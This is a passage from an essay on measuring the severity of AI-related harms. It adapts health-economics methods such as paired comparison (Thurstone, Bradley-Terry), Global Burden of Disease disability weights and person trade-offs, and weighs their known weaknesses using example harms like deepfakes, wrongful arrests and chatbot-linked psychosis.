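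Inconsistent descriptions can reverse the ranking of two harms. The 2010 weight for losing one arm was 0.130, but the weight for losing both arms was only 0.044. The description of losing both arms specified a person who had received treatment, while the description of losing one arm covered people with or without treatment. When the European researchers described treated cases separately, the weights were 0.048 for one arm and 0.121 for both.

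Naming the cause of a harm may also bias the answers if the label is stigmatised, so both surveys generally left out the name of the disease. The 2010 descriptions of drug disorders were an exception. Opioid dependence received a weight of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for drug disorders as a group in earlier estimates. Salomon and colleagues suspect that some respondents were expressing moral disapproval of drug use.

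A description of a rights-based harm has to include enough about the cause to show why the event was wrong. A night in jail may be justified, so the description needs facts such as the person's innocence and the lack of evidence. It can omit facts that would only bias judges against whoever or whatever caused the harm, such as the company's name or the use of AI.

Duration needs to be treated differently here than in the health surveys. The European researchers told some respondents that a condition would last a week and others that it would last for life, to keep its severity separate from its length. Severity weights for AI harms cover the whole harm, including its length. Three Dutch studies also included duration by describing a full year, for instance one with seven days of gastroenteritis and good health for the rest. Critics argued that this method gives too much weight to brief, mild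 illnesses. People rating AI harms might likewise give too much weight to a single dramatic night in jail.

### Describing a partly social harm

Gambling does much of its damage through lost money and strained relationships, as many AI harms do. *A framework for indirect elicitation of the public health impact of gambling* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) reviews two studies, from Australia and New Zealand, that assigned disability weights to gambling. The researchers asked gamblers what harms they had experienced and used the answers to write neutral accounts of people at different levels of risk. Gamblers, non-gamblers and experts then compared these accounts with other health conditions. They also said how much of their life they would give up to avoid living that way (the time trade-off method).

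The Australian weights were 0.14 for low-risk gamblers, 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.46 for problem gamblers. Experts and the public broadly agreed. An analysis that used gamblers' ratings of their own wellbeing, without any descriptions, gave nearly identical results.

Critics object that some of the reported harms, such as reduced savings, are just ordinary consequences of having a hobby. Browne and colleagues reply that judges were free to ignore anything they considered trivial. A harder objection to answer is that gamblers may blame gambling for problems they would have had anyway, or that come from another disorder. Judges can't correct for this because they see only the finished description. A description based on reports from chatbot users who became psychotic could contain the same error if some of them were already unwell.

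The gambling weights also depend on a broad meaning of harm. Browne and colleagues use definitions that cover both health and wellbeing, so debts and broken relationships can count. The European survey asked only about health. Problem gambling's 0.46 and a treated spinal cord injury's 0.298 are both called disability weights, but because they rest on different meanings of harm, the higher number doesn't show that problem gambling is worse.

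### Six descriptions of AI harms

The rest of the comparison uses the descriptions below as examples. Each is about a 40-year-old who was in good health before the harm. Judges would see only the right-hand column.

| Harm | Description |
|---|---|
| Death in a vehicle crash | The person dies within minutes in a vehicle crash that they did nothing to cause. |
| Broken leg | The person breaks a bone in their lower leg. They are in severe pain for a week, wear a cast for two months and miss six weeks of work on full pay. After four months they walk normally and without pain. |
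| Psychotic episode after long chatbot use | Over several weeks the person becomes convinced of things that are not true. They barely sleep, quarrel with their family and spend three weeks in a psychiatric hospital. The false beliefs fade within two months. The person returns to work after six months but fears another episode. |
| Sexualised deepfake seen by acquaintances | Someone makes a realistic fake sexual image of the person without their consent and sends it to 30 people they know, including colleagues. The person finds out a week later. They feel humiliated and avoid friends and colleagues for three months. |
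| Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Police arrest the person for a crime they did not commit, relying on a mistaken identification and no other evidence. The person spends one night in jail. They fear going to prison until the prosecutor drops the charges three months later. |
| Six months without benefits after an automated error | A government office wrongly stops the person's benefits, which are their main income. They fall behind on rent, borrow from relatives and sometimes skip meals. After six months the office admits its mistake and pays everything it owes. |

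Short descriptions leave gaps. Salomon and colleagues point out that brevity can increase disagreement, because people fill the gaps from their own experience, but it can also hide disagreement by omitting details that people would have disagreed about.

The description of the death leaves out how long the person would otherwise have lived and whether they had children. A judge who imagines that the person left behind two children may be rating the harm to all three people.

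The description of the broken leg is the most complete, though it omits whether anyone was at fault. The European disability weight for a recent lower-leg fracture was 0.044, so four months with one amounts to about 0.015 DALYs. Measured by health alone, the death equals about 2,700 broken legs if it takes away 40 years of life. Judges who also consider the missed work might well choose a different number.

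Judges don't learn whether the person having the psychotic episode entered hospital voluntarily or was forced to, and force would add a loss of liberty. They also don't learn whether the episode ever returns. Leaving the chatbot out of the description prevents bias against AI, but it also hides any wrong a company committed by selling a product that encouraged the delusions.

The deepfake description leaves out the person's sex, whether the acquaintances believed the image was real and whether copies still exist. Researchers could test whether judges count a wrong that the victim never notices by using a second version that replaces the last two sentences with "The person never finds out, and nobody treats them differently." If judges saw no harm in that version, they would be counting only the effects.

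The arrest might leave a police record, and the neighbours might have seen it. This description leaves out the money Dillon lost, so it is milder than his case in at least that respect.

The benefits description leaves out whether the landlord began eviction proceedings, whether anyone answered the person's complaints, and whether there were any children. If so, they may have skipped meals too, and each child would be another person harmed.

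## Paired comparison: asking which harm is worse

The six descriptions make fifteen pairs. In a paired comparison, judges say only which harm in each pair is worse, so the scores have to be calculated from the share of judges who chose each harm. If 95% of judges called the psychotic episode worse than the broken leg, and only 55% called it worse than the wrongful arrest, the episode would probably sit further from the leg than from the arrest on the severity scale. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, turned this idea into a method of measurement in 1927.

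### From votes to distances

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), treated each judgment as a noisy reading of a hidden quantity, which for harms is severity. A judge may find the deepfake worse one day than the next, and another judge may find it milder on both days. Thurstone assumed that the readings of each item follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, with small deviations common and large ones rare. A judge picks whichever harm gives the higher reading at that moment. Two harms of equal typical severity therefore split the vote evenly, and the vote becomes more lopsided as the gap between them grows.

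Working backwards from the vote gives the gap:

S₁ − S₂ = z × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the typical severities of the two harms, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of their readings, and r is the correlation between the two readings in the same judgment. The observed vote share determines z, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. A share of 50% gives a z of 0, 69% gives 0.5, 84% gives 1 and 98% gives about 2.

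The full formula has too many unknowns to solve, because every pair could have a different correlation. Thurstone therefore set out five versions with progressively stronger assumptions. In the simplest, all the readings have the same spread and are uncorrelated, so the square root is the same for every pair. Researchers can use that square root as the unit of the scale, and the distance between two harms is then z.

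Suppose 69% of judges call the deepfake worse than the broken leg, and 84% call the psychotic episode worse than the deepfake. These percentages correspond to distances of 0.5 and 1.0 on the severity scale. If all three harms lie on one scale, the episode is 1.5 above the leg, and 93% of judges should call it worse. Researchers can test this prediction by asking judges to compare those two harms directly. If only 80% chose the episode, the direct distance would be 0.84 instead of 1.5, and the three harms would not fit on one scale. The five-level scales used for AI incidents don't allow this check.

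Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a logistic version in 1952. It is now one of the most widely used models for paired comparisons, according to Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. The probability that judges call the first harm worse is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

so the distance is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Distances add, which means that odds multiply. In the invented example, 69% is odds of about 2.2 to 1 and 84% is odds of 5.25 to 1. Multiplying them gives 11.7 to 1, or 92%, against 93% from Thurstone's model. The two models use different units, but they usually lead to much the same scale.

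### Thurstone's scale of offences

Thurstone soon tried the method on moral opinion. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he listed 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and gave all 171 pairs to 266 students at his university. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair and had to choose even if that meant guessing. Some students in a trial run did not know the legal terms, so he added a sheet of definitions.

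For each offence, Thurstone converted the votes into distances from all the others and added them up, so no single pair decided its place. He set vagrancy, the mildest, at zero. All four sex offences ranked above every property offence. Rape ranked as the most serious offence, although 56% of the students had judged homicide more serious when they compared the two directly. Thurstone thought unreliable data might explain the reversal.

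He then estimated the spread of readings for each offence and used the results to predict the votes. Seduction, which then usually meant persuading a woman into sex with a false promise of marriage, had a scale value of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438. Forgery had a value of 1.562 and a spread of 0.613. Dividing the gap of 0.711 by √(0.438² + 0.613²) gives a z of 0.94, which predicts that 83% of students would call seduction worse, and 82% did. Some other predictions were off by as much as 9 percentage points.

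Thurstone could reproduce the results of 171 votes fairly closely from fewer than 40 numbers. He had calculated those numbers from the same votes, which weakens the test, but the fit still suggests that the students were judging on something like a single scale, at least when they compared crimes with one another. Thurstone added that he had measured how serious the offences seemed to students, who might be wrong about the actual consequences.

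Opinions also change. Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same pairs and definitions to 260 college students about 70 years later. The old and new scale values had a correlation of 0.51, which Stone calls remarkably similar, although it means that the 1927 values account for only about a quarter of the variation in the later ones. The one clear outlier was bootlegging, the illegal sale of alcohol, which students rated as more serious in 1927, during Prohibition. A scale of AI harms might become outdated faster, because many people are still finding out what a deepfake can do to someone.

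Thurstone's students saw only the names of offences, and "larceny" could mean the theft of a bicycle or of someone's life savings. *Scaling the perception of crime severity using Thurstone's method of paired comparisons*, a master's thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, used descriptions of one or two sentences that varied the financial or physical harm to the victim. Each crime's position on the scale changed systematically with the harm, which is encouraging for a severity scale because it means judges were responding to what happened to the victim as well as to the type of crime.

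### The 2010 disability weights

Salomon and colleagues used paired comparison on a far larger scale for the 2010 Global Burden of Disease study. They surveyed 13,902 adults, through home visits in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and by telephone in the United States. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries took part online. In Bangladesh, 43% of respondents had no schooling, while 93% of online respondents had gone on to higher education.

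Each question described two imaginary people with different health conditions and asked who was healthier. A computer drew the pairs at random. The household surveys covered 108 conditions that could plausibly last a lifetime, and each respondent answered 15 questions. The online survey covered all 220 conditions in the study.

The surveys produced 379,492 answers. Salomon and colleagues analysed them with a probit regression, which is essentially Thurstone's simplest model fitted to every condition at once. The regression finds the severities that make the observed answers most likely. It can estimate the difference in severity even between two conditions that were rarely compared with each other, because respondents compared both with many of the same other conditions.

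To check whether people in different places agreed, Salomon and colleagues also analysed each survey separately and compared the results with the combined ones. The correlations were 0.9 or higher for every survey except the one in Bangladesh, where the answers were noisiest and the correlation was 0.75. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, since each survey was also part of the combined data. But the results of the Tanzanian and online surveys, which shared no data and whose respondents had the least and the most education, had a correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that quite different groups put the conditions in a similar order with similar spacing.

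Individual respondents were less consistent. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) combined these surveys with a later European one. About 7,810 people saw the same pair in their first and fifteenth questions, and 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. The averages can still be stable because random changes largely cancel out over thousands of people.

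The table shows some of the 2010 weights.

| Condition | Weight | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mild hearing loss | 0.005 | 0.002–0.012 |
| Mild anxiety disorder | 0.030 | 0.017–0.048 |
| Recent fracture of the kneecap, lower leg or ankle | 0.087 | 0.055–0.127 |
| Fractured spine | 0.132 | 0.085–0.195 |
| Moderate anxiety disorder | 0.149 | 0.101–0.210 |
| Severe anxiety disorder | 0.523 | 0.365–0.684 |
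| Severe episode of depression | 0.655 | 0.469–0.816 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.756 | 0.571–0.894 |

Acute schizophrenia had the highest weight of all 220 conditions. Every type of broken bone had a weight below 0.4, well below that of severe depression. Ordinary people were therefore willing and able to compare physical with psychological harms, and they did not treat the psychological ones as minor. The survey included no rights-based harms, so it can't show whether people would compare those as readily.

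### Finding the zero and the unit

Votes on pairs measure only the gaps between harms, so the scale has no natural zero point. Its unit comes from the random variation in people's judgments and has no fixed relation to the severity of death. The psychotic episode and the broken leg could be 1.5 units apart whether both are trivial or both are nearly as bad as dying.

Salomon and colleagues took the missing information from a different kind of question. One version of the online survey asked people to compare two health programmes, one of which saved lives while the other prevented a less serious condition in a larger number of people. The answers gave rough weights for 30 conditions by the logic of the person trade-off, the subject of the next section. Salomon and colleagues then fitted a line of the form

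S = a + b × ln(w / (1 − w))

where S is a condition's place on the paired-comparison scale and w is its weight. They used the line to convert the places of all 220 conditions into weights.

Using a logarithm can change a harm's weight substantially, even when the judges' answers stay the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trade-off questions gave the broken leg a weight of 0.01 and the psychotic episode a weight of 0.10. In the earlier example, the deepfake was a third of the way from the leg to the episode. If weights rose in a straight line along the scale, the deepfake would have a weight of 0.04, equal to four broken legs. On the logarithmic curve, its weight is 0.022, or about two broken legs.

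Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, argues that nobody has validated the conversion of paired comparisons into weights on a supposed ratio scale, or explained it well enough for readers to judge whether the results are plausible. Salomon and colleagues chose the logarithmic form because earlier data on disability weights seemed to fit it. A researcher weighing AI harms would have no such earlier data, but could ask trade-off questions about several harms across the range of severity, instead of just two, and see which curve fits.

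The later European survey also asked some respondents trade-off questions about health programmes. Salomon and colleagues examined how the answers varied with the number of people helped and the severity of the condition, and the pattern suggested that a large share of respondents had answered at random. They discarded the survey's trade-off answers and reused the ones from 2010.

As a result, how illness was weighed against death still depended entirely on people who had volunteered for the 2010 online survey. Villagers in Bangladesh helped to decide whether blindness is worse than back pain, but not how either compares with dying. Salomon and colleagues had acknowledged in 2012 that they could not tell whether people in different countries would weigh death against illness in the same way.

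In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (2016), Ock, Ahn and colleagues tried to anchor the scale without trade-off questions. They added "full health" and "being dead" to a list of 256 health conditions and had 5,916 people judge random pairs. They turned each condition's result into a predicted probability and rescaled the probabilities so that full health was 0 and being dead was 1. For comparison, they also anchored the results with questions about health programmes, as in the 2010 study.

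| Condition | 2010 weight | Korean weight, pairs only | Korean weight, pairs and programme questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild short-term infection | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.232 |
| Severe angina | 0.167 | 0.470 | 0.320 |
| Metastatic cancer | 0.484 | 0.596 | 0.346 |
| Terminal illness without medication | 0.519 | 0.737 | 0.370 |

The 2010 weights and the pairs-only weights correlated fairly well (0.796), but the exchange rates differ greatly. One lost year of life counts the same as 200 years of mild infection in the first column, nine years in the second and about four in the third. The two Korean columns use largely the same paired comparisons, so most of the difference between them must come from the anchoring.

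Ock and colleagues prefer the pairs-only weights because these are simpler to calculate, spread more evenly between 0 and 1, and rise steadily from mild to severe forms of the same condition. The weights also had a correlation of 0.83 with values from a separate Korean study for 25 standard health profiles. These are good reasons to trust the order of the weights, but they don't show that a condition with a weight of 0.5 is half as bad as death, because the even spread could come from the rescaling.

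A person with no problems in any of the five areas of a standard health questionnaire got a weight of 0.116, which suggests that the bottom of the scale is too high. Ock and colleagues point out that the formula from the separate Korean study also starts above zero, at 0.096. An offset of that size would still be a serious error on a scale for AI harms. It would add about a tenth of a death to every incident in which someone was barely affected, so a thousand such incidents would appear as bad as a hundred deaths.

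### Disagreement and distance

A more basic criticism is that the votes measure how much judges disagree, which may have little to do with how far apart the harms are. Nearly everyone would say that two nights in jail are worse than one, so the model would place them very far apart, even though the second night might add only a little harm. People might also hold strong and opposite views about whether a broken leg is worse than a wrongful arrest, so the vote could split evenly and make the two appear equally severe.

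Thurstone saw part of this problem himself. Equal majorities mean equal distances between items only if the items are equally ambiguous. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), he imagined three samples of handwriting, each better but also harder to judge than the last. By his calculation, 71% of judges would prefer the second to the first and 71% the third to the second, even though the second gap was one and a half times the size of the first.

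Comparing every harm with many others helps, because one night in jail and two nights would get similar votes against a broken leg, a deepfake or six months without benefits, and those comparisons would bring the two close together on the scale. Researchers can also avoid pairing near-duplicates. In the European survey, Salomon and colleagues tested old and new descriptions of the same condition but never showed both in one pair. With enough data, researchers can also estimate a separate spread for each harm, as Thurstone did for his offences.

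These remedies work less well if a whole category of harm is ambiguous. Rights-based harms may well be, since judges have to decide how much a wrong matters in addition to its effects. Readings may also be correlated within a category. A judge who takes humiliation very seriously will probably give high readings to both the deepfake and the arrest. If the correlation between the two readings is 0.5, a given vote corresponds to a gap about 30% smaller than it would with no correlation. Thurstone's simplest model ignores this, so it would exaggerate gaps between similar harms relative to gaps between unlike ones, which is a problem for a scale meant to compare unlike harms.

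The model also assumes that judges' opinions vary around a common view. Thurstone thought this safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Suppose half the judges care a great deal about rights, and 95% of them call the arrest worse than the broken leg, while only 25% of the other half agree. The combined vote is 60%, which looks like a close call even though each group had a clear majority. Repeating some questions would help separate real division from noise, because people with firm views would give the same answer again. If the division is real, it would be more honest to publish a scale for each group than an average that reflects neither group's view.

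Near-unanimous votes cause a different problem, because a single judge can change the distance much more. With 100 judges, a change from 55 votes to 54 moves the distance by only about 0.025, but a change from 99 to 98 moves it by 0.27. If all 100 agree, the distance is infinite. Thurstone gave such pairs less weight, and under his formula a 99% vote gets about a ninth of the weight of a 55% vote.

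This matters most for death. Almost every judge will say that dying is worse than a broken leg, so their answers give very little information about how much worse it is. To estimate that gap, the list needs harms in between, including some that a fair number of judges would consider as bad as death. Complete paralysis might work as a physical example, and decades in prison after a wrongful conviction as a rights-based one. Apart from the death itself, none of the six example descriptions is nearly that severe.

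Economists might also object that the judges give nothing up. Someone who calls the arrest worse than the broken leg doesn't have to say how many broken legs they would accept to prevent one arrest. Defenders can reply that people with no schooling could take part because the question was so simple, and that a few trade-off questions can supply the exchange rates. That reply is reasonable, but the Korean results show how much then depends on those few questions.

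Nord also doubts that respondents were all answering the same question. He argues that "health" has no single clear meaning when people must use it to compare very different problems with each other and with death. The word probably leads people to judge conditions they associate with being ill more harshly, and physical disabilities, which they don't, more favourably. He says people don't think of being dead as illness either, which is a problem for any survey that asks whether a dead person is "healthier" than a sick one. Asking which harm was "worse for the person" would avoid that problem, but "worse" is even broader than "health".

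Nord's last complaint is that Salomon and colleagues clearly overstated international agreement. The European survey is partial evidence against this, since most of its weights for conditions with unchanged descriptions were close to the 2010 weights. Salomon and colleagues concluded that wording matters more than nationality. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after they added difficulties in communicating and relating to other people to its description.

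But much of the evidence for agreement is correlational, and the Korean study shows that two sets of weights can correlate highly and still be very different. The differences matter most for mild harms. Haagsma and colleagues reviewed 22 sets of disability weights and found that the figures for similar mild conditions often differed by a factor of two or more. Using a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.01 doubles the total for an incident that mildly harmed a million people, even though the gap looks negligible on a chart.

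### How many pairs a list needs

A list of n harms contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Six harms make 15 pairs, 60 make 1,770, and the 220 conditions in the 2010 study make 24,090. Researchers don't have to ask about every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons links each harm to all the others.

Paired comparisons need enough judges to give a precise distance. If 100 people compare the deepfake with the broken leg and 69 call the deepfake worse, the estimated distance is 0.5, with a margin of error from roughly 0.25 to 0.75. With 1,000 people, that range narrows to between 0.42 and 0.58. Each person could judge all fifteen pairs of the example harms in one short survey.

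For longer lists, the best evidence on how many comparisons are needed comes from education, where teachers use paired comparison to rank pupils' work. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 such exercises, which found that about ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough for a reliable ranking. For 60 harms, that would mean 600 judgments at most. This is probably far too few for severity weights, because teachers are likely to agree more about essays than the public does about unlike harms, and because weights require accurate gaps between harms, which a ranking doesn't. Conditions in the 2010 study appeared in an average of about 3,450 comparisons each.

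An adaptive design saves judges' time by using earlier answers to choose the next pair. Once fifty judges have all said that death is worse than the broken leg, a computer can drop that pair and show the deepfake and the arrest more often. Jayasinghe and colleagues tested several rules for choosing pairs on simulated data. Choosing the pair with the least predictable result gave the most accurate rankings when the simulated judges made few or moderate errors. When the judges were very erratic, choosing the pairs that would best separate the items' estimated positions worked better.

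At a moderate level of noise, replacing 30% of the answers with random choices to simulate careless respondents also had surprisingly little effect on the rankings. Real respondents may distort the rankings more, though, if many of them misread a description in the same way, because shared mistakes don't cancel out.

Adaptive designs can make results look more reliable than they are. Later pairs depend on earlier answers, so a few lucky or unlucky votes at the start can affect everything that follows. A sensible precaution is to draw some of the pairs at random throughout, and Jayasinghe and colleagues rely on this in their proof that the estimates eventually settle on the right values. The random pairs would also keep testing whether 93% of judges call the psychotic episode worse than the broken leg. Adaptive selection alone would seldom choose that pair, because the answer would already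 look settled.

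## Person trade-off: asking how many cases equal one death

Person trade-offs can measure what paired comparisons barely reveal, which is how much worse death is than a mild harm. Judges say how many broken legs someone would have to prevent for it to be as good as preventing one death. Patrick, Bush and Chen devised the method in 1973, as Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt (2009) recount in *When are person tradeoffs valid?*

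### From an answer to a weight

In a person trade-off, a judge might compare two safety programmes that cost the same. One would prevent a single death in a vehicle crash, and the other would prevent some number of psychotic episodes like the one in the harm descriptions. Almost everyone will choose to prevent the death if that number is one, but many people will switch if it is 10,000. The point of indifference is the number in between at which the judge finds the two programmes equally good.

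Few people can immediately say how many cases equal one death. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* (2025) describes finding the number in steps. Respondents first chose between programmes that helped equal numbers of people, and follow-up questions then repeatedly split the range to find the point where they were indifferent. For AI harms, an interviewer might compare one death with 100 episodes of a harm, then 10, then 50, and stop at 20 because the judge can no longer choose.

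The answer gives a weight by simple division:

weight of harm B = weight of harm A × (cases of A ÷ cases of B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that preventing one death (weight 1) is as good as preventing 20 psychotic episodes. Each episode then weighs 1/20, or 0.05. If preventing one episode is as good as preventing 5 deepfakes, each deepfake weighs 0.05/5, or 0.01. Preventing one death should then be as good as preventing 100 deepfakes.

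The interviewer can check this by asking the same judge to compare death with deepfakes directly. If the judge says 1,000 deepfakes equal one death, each deepfake weighs only 0.001. Deepfakes of 500 people would then count as five deaths by the first route and half a death by the direct comparison, and the judge's answers don't show which is right.

### The 1996 disability weights

According to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (2026), the panel behind the first Global Burden of Disease weights, drawn mostly from rich countries, used person trade-offs for 22 "indicator" conditions and placed the rest by analogy. Haagsma and colleagues count 483 health states in all, so fewer than one in twenty were valued directly by a trade-off. Üstün, Rehm and colleagues report resulting weights including 0.223 for angina, 0.619 for major depression and 0.895 for quadriplegia.

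The panel answered two versions of the question. In the life-extension version, they said how many people with a condition such as blindness would have to live a year longer to match the benefit of an extra year for 1,000 healthy people. In the cure version, they said how many people would have to be free of the condition for a year to match the benefit of saving 1,000 people from death for a year. If the answer is k, the condition's weight is 1 − 1,000/k in the life-extension version and 1,000/k in the cure version.

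Both versions were supposed to give the same weight, so an answer to one fixed the answer to the other.

| Weight of blindness | Required life-extension answer | Required cure answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 1,111 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Participants whose answers did not match had to change them. Mansley and Elbasha (2003), in *Preferences and person trade-offs*, object that the organisers presented this requirement as a matter of logic. They prove that a rational person's answers need to match only under particular assumptions about social value, which some participants may not have shared. Changing their answers would have made those participants misreport their views.

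Michaud, McKenna and colleagues (2006), in *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996*, tested whether Americans would produce different weights. They recruited 35 volunteers from health agencies and charities, put them in four small groups and had them answer both versions of the question. The table compares some of their weights with those from similar exercises in other countries, which had 192 participants in total.

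| Condition | US median | US mean | Median elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Blindness | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Major depression | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Quadriplegia | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The correlations between the medians from different exercises ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, and Michaud and colleagues concluded that it was reasonable to use the 1996 weights for the United States. Even so, the results for mild conditions again differed widely. One lost year of life equals 33 years of infertility by the US median, 11 by the median elsewhere, and 9 by the US mean. Publishing a single exchange rate therefore also requires choosing how to average, and for infertility that choice changed the rate more than the choice of country did.

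### The objection from disability discrimination

Arnesen and Nord (1999) argued in *The value of DALY life* that the matching rule pushed participants into devaluing disabled people's lives. If a panellist thinks a blind person's life is exactly as worth extending as a sighted person's, they answer 1,000 to the life-extension question, which gives blindness a weight of 0. By the matching rule, no number of cures could then be as good as saving 1,000 lives, so curing blindness would be worth nothing, which few people believe. A panellist who thinks 5,000 cures would be as good as saving 1,000 lives has to change their life-extension answer to 1,250, which means saying that extending 1,250 blind people's lives is only as good as extending 1,000 sighted people's.

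Essink-Bot and colleagues, who ran a European project on disability weights, replied in a letter to the journal that the weights describe how severe a condition is and don't imply that people who have it are worth less. They argued that if blindness had no weight, preventing it would bring no measurable benefit, and that this would really discriminate against disabled people when governments allocate money. But they agreed that the two questions need not give the same weight, because they are "simply different questions".

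The letter also attacked Arnesen and Nord's small survey of 11 other participants in a 1998 workshop on the method, because it left out the organisers. Arnesen and Nord answered that organisers could hardly judge what the workshop was like for participants. Eleven people's impressions of one workshop are weak evidence, but the main objection rests instead on arithmetic that anyone can check.

For *Trading people versus trading time*, Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005) interviewed 64 members of the American public, who thought aloud as they answered and were not made to reconcile their answers. In a group of 22 who chose between saving people with paraplegia and saving healthy people from a fatal infection, 91% valued the lives equally. Most of them had just said that they would rather live fewer years in good health than 50 years with paraplegia. One man said that paraplegia definitely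 leaves you worse off, but that a public health official should "value life either way". This supports Arnesen and Nord, because it shows that people can think, without contradiction, that a condition is bad and that those who have it have an equal claim to be saved.

The Global Burden of Disease researchers later dropped the life-extension question. Arnesen and Nord report that study leader Murray and his colleagues had proposed a new approach by May 1999. The programme comparisons that anchored the 2010 weights resembled the cure question.

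A form of the objection remains even without the matching rule. Esposito and Hassoun, in *Measuring Health Burden without Discriminating Against the Disabled*, describe two people aged 60 who could each live to 80. One has a disability with a weight of 0.6 and will die of a heart attack without treatment. The other is healthy but, without treatment, will have a stroke that causes a disability with a weight of 0.7. Saving the disabled person's life averts 20 × 0.4 = 8 DALYs, and preventing the other's disability averts 20 × 0.7 = 14. If only one can be treated, averting the most DALYs means letting the disabled person die. If that person had been healthy beforehand, saving them would have averted 20 DALYs and taken priority.

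Esposito and Hassoun would add a fixed amount for each year of life, whatever the person's health. Ubel, Nord and others had earlier suggested giving every life saved the full value of 1. A severity scale for AI incidents can do much the same by giving every death a weight of 1, whether or not the victim was disabled. Disabled people's deaths would again count for less if the scale instead counted years of life lost and gave less weight to years in poor health.

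### What people do with the question

The other interviews by Damschroder and colleagues show how widely answers can vary. In one group, 22 people compared saving 100 people from a fatal infection with treating spinal injuries to prevent paraplegia. The median answer was that preventing 135 cases of paraplegia was as good as saving the 100 lives, which gives paraplegia a weight of 0.74. But the middle half of the answers ranged from 100 to 3,250 cases, which gives weights from 1 down to 0.03.

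A third group of 20 people was asked how many cures of moderate leg pain would equal 100 cures of severe shortness of breath. The median was 650, but at least a quarter would not accept any number as equal. One woman said she would still cure the hundred people with shortness of breath and "let the six billion deal with it". Her answer implies that leg pain is infinitely less important than breathlessness, but she did think leg pain was a harm, because she called it "a drag".

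Two others in this group declined to choose whom to treat, and the researchers took this to mean that both cures were equally valuable. They therefore gave leg pain no weight if a respondent always chose the breathless patients, and the same weight as breathlessness if the respondent refused to choose. Neither weight seems to match what the respondent thought. It would be better to report such answers separately, along with the share of people who gave them.

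Refusals can be common. In *Who should receive treatment?* (2018), 63 of 261 respondents would not trade one patient group against another in any scenario. Some people refuse on principle, while others may find the question confusing. Wiedermann and Frick advise against using person trade-offs in paper questionnaires, because most people need an interviewer or a computer to guide them to the point of indifference.

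That guidance can affect the answer. Damschroder and colleagues cite evidence that people settle on different numbers depending on whether an interviewer works upwards or downwards. They therefore let participants name any number. For those who couldn't, the search started from an upper limit of six billion. In the 2025 study of distributive preferences, some respondents got the questions in ascending order and others in descending order, so that the researchers could check for this effect.

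The way a case is framed also affects people's answers. Damschroder and colleagues suspect that people valued preventing paraplegia so highly because they were picturing the shock of a new injury. In a follow-up study they mention, participants who were encouraged to think about how well they adapt to difficult situations put a significantly higher value on saving someone who would then be paralysed. The AI harm descriptions all begin with a healthy person to whom something bad suddenly happens, so judges may likewise focus on the first days after an arrest or a deepfake rather than on the months that follow.

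Discussion can change the numbers even more. *Cross-national agreement on disability weights* (Schwarzinger, 2003) compared person trade-offs with two other methods in panels totalling 232 participants from England, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. After the panels talked, their person trade-off figure changed by 529,000 people for severe asthma and 307,000 for severe depression. These are presumably averages, which a few people can shift enormously by changing an answer of several million. The median, or an average of the weights instead of the raw numbers, would be much less sensitive to such changes.

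Death may not be the top of the scale. In the same panels, a quarter of the participants thought that preventing fewer than 100 cases of quadriplegia would be as good as saving 100 lives, so they considered quadriplegia worse than death. Another 17% thought the two were equally bad. Capping every weight at 1, the weight of death, would overrule the quarter who considered quadriplegia worse. Answers about quadriplegia differed significantly between countries, but not between health professionals and other people.

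### The multiplication test

The hypothetical judge who answered 1,000 deepfakes instead of 100 broke the rule that exchange rates multiply. If a pound is worth 100 pence and a coat costs 50 pounds, the coat costs 5,000 pence.

Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004), in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade‐off responses*, tested this by asking 44 master's students to compare four chronic health states and a fatal one in all ten pairs. The analysis kept only the 39 students who were willing to trade and had ranked the states consistently. None of the 39 gave answers that met even a minimum standard for multiplicative transitivity.

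Comparisons without death did no better, so the failure does not seem to come from death's special status. Comparing states of similar severity did not help either. Twenty-two students answered again with 100 people in the reference group instead of 10, in case small numbers had forced them into crude answers, but that made no difference. The sample was small and included only students, though there is little reason to think the general public would find the arithmetic easier.

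A severity scale for AI harms would be vulnerable to this, because its weights would depend on which comparisons the researchers chose. They could reduce the problem by asking for both the direct comparison and the chain, showing judges any mismatch and letting them revise whichever answer they think is wrong. Unlike the 1996 matching rule, which required two different questions to have the same answer, this check relies on multiplication, which has to hold for any set of numbers used as exchange rates. Judges who still can't reconcile their answers should be free to leave them as they are, since a forced figure would hide the uncertainty.

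### When a trade-off is valid

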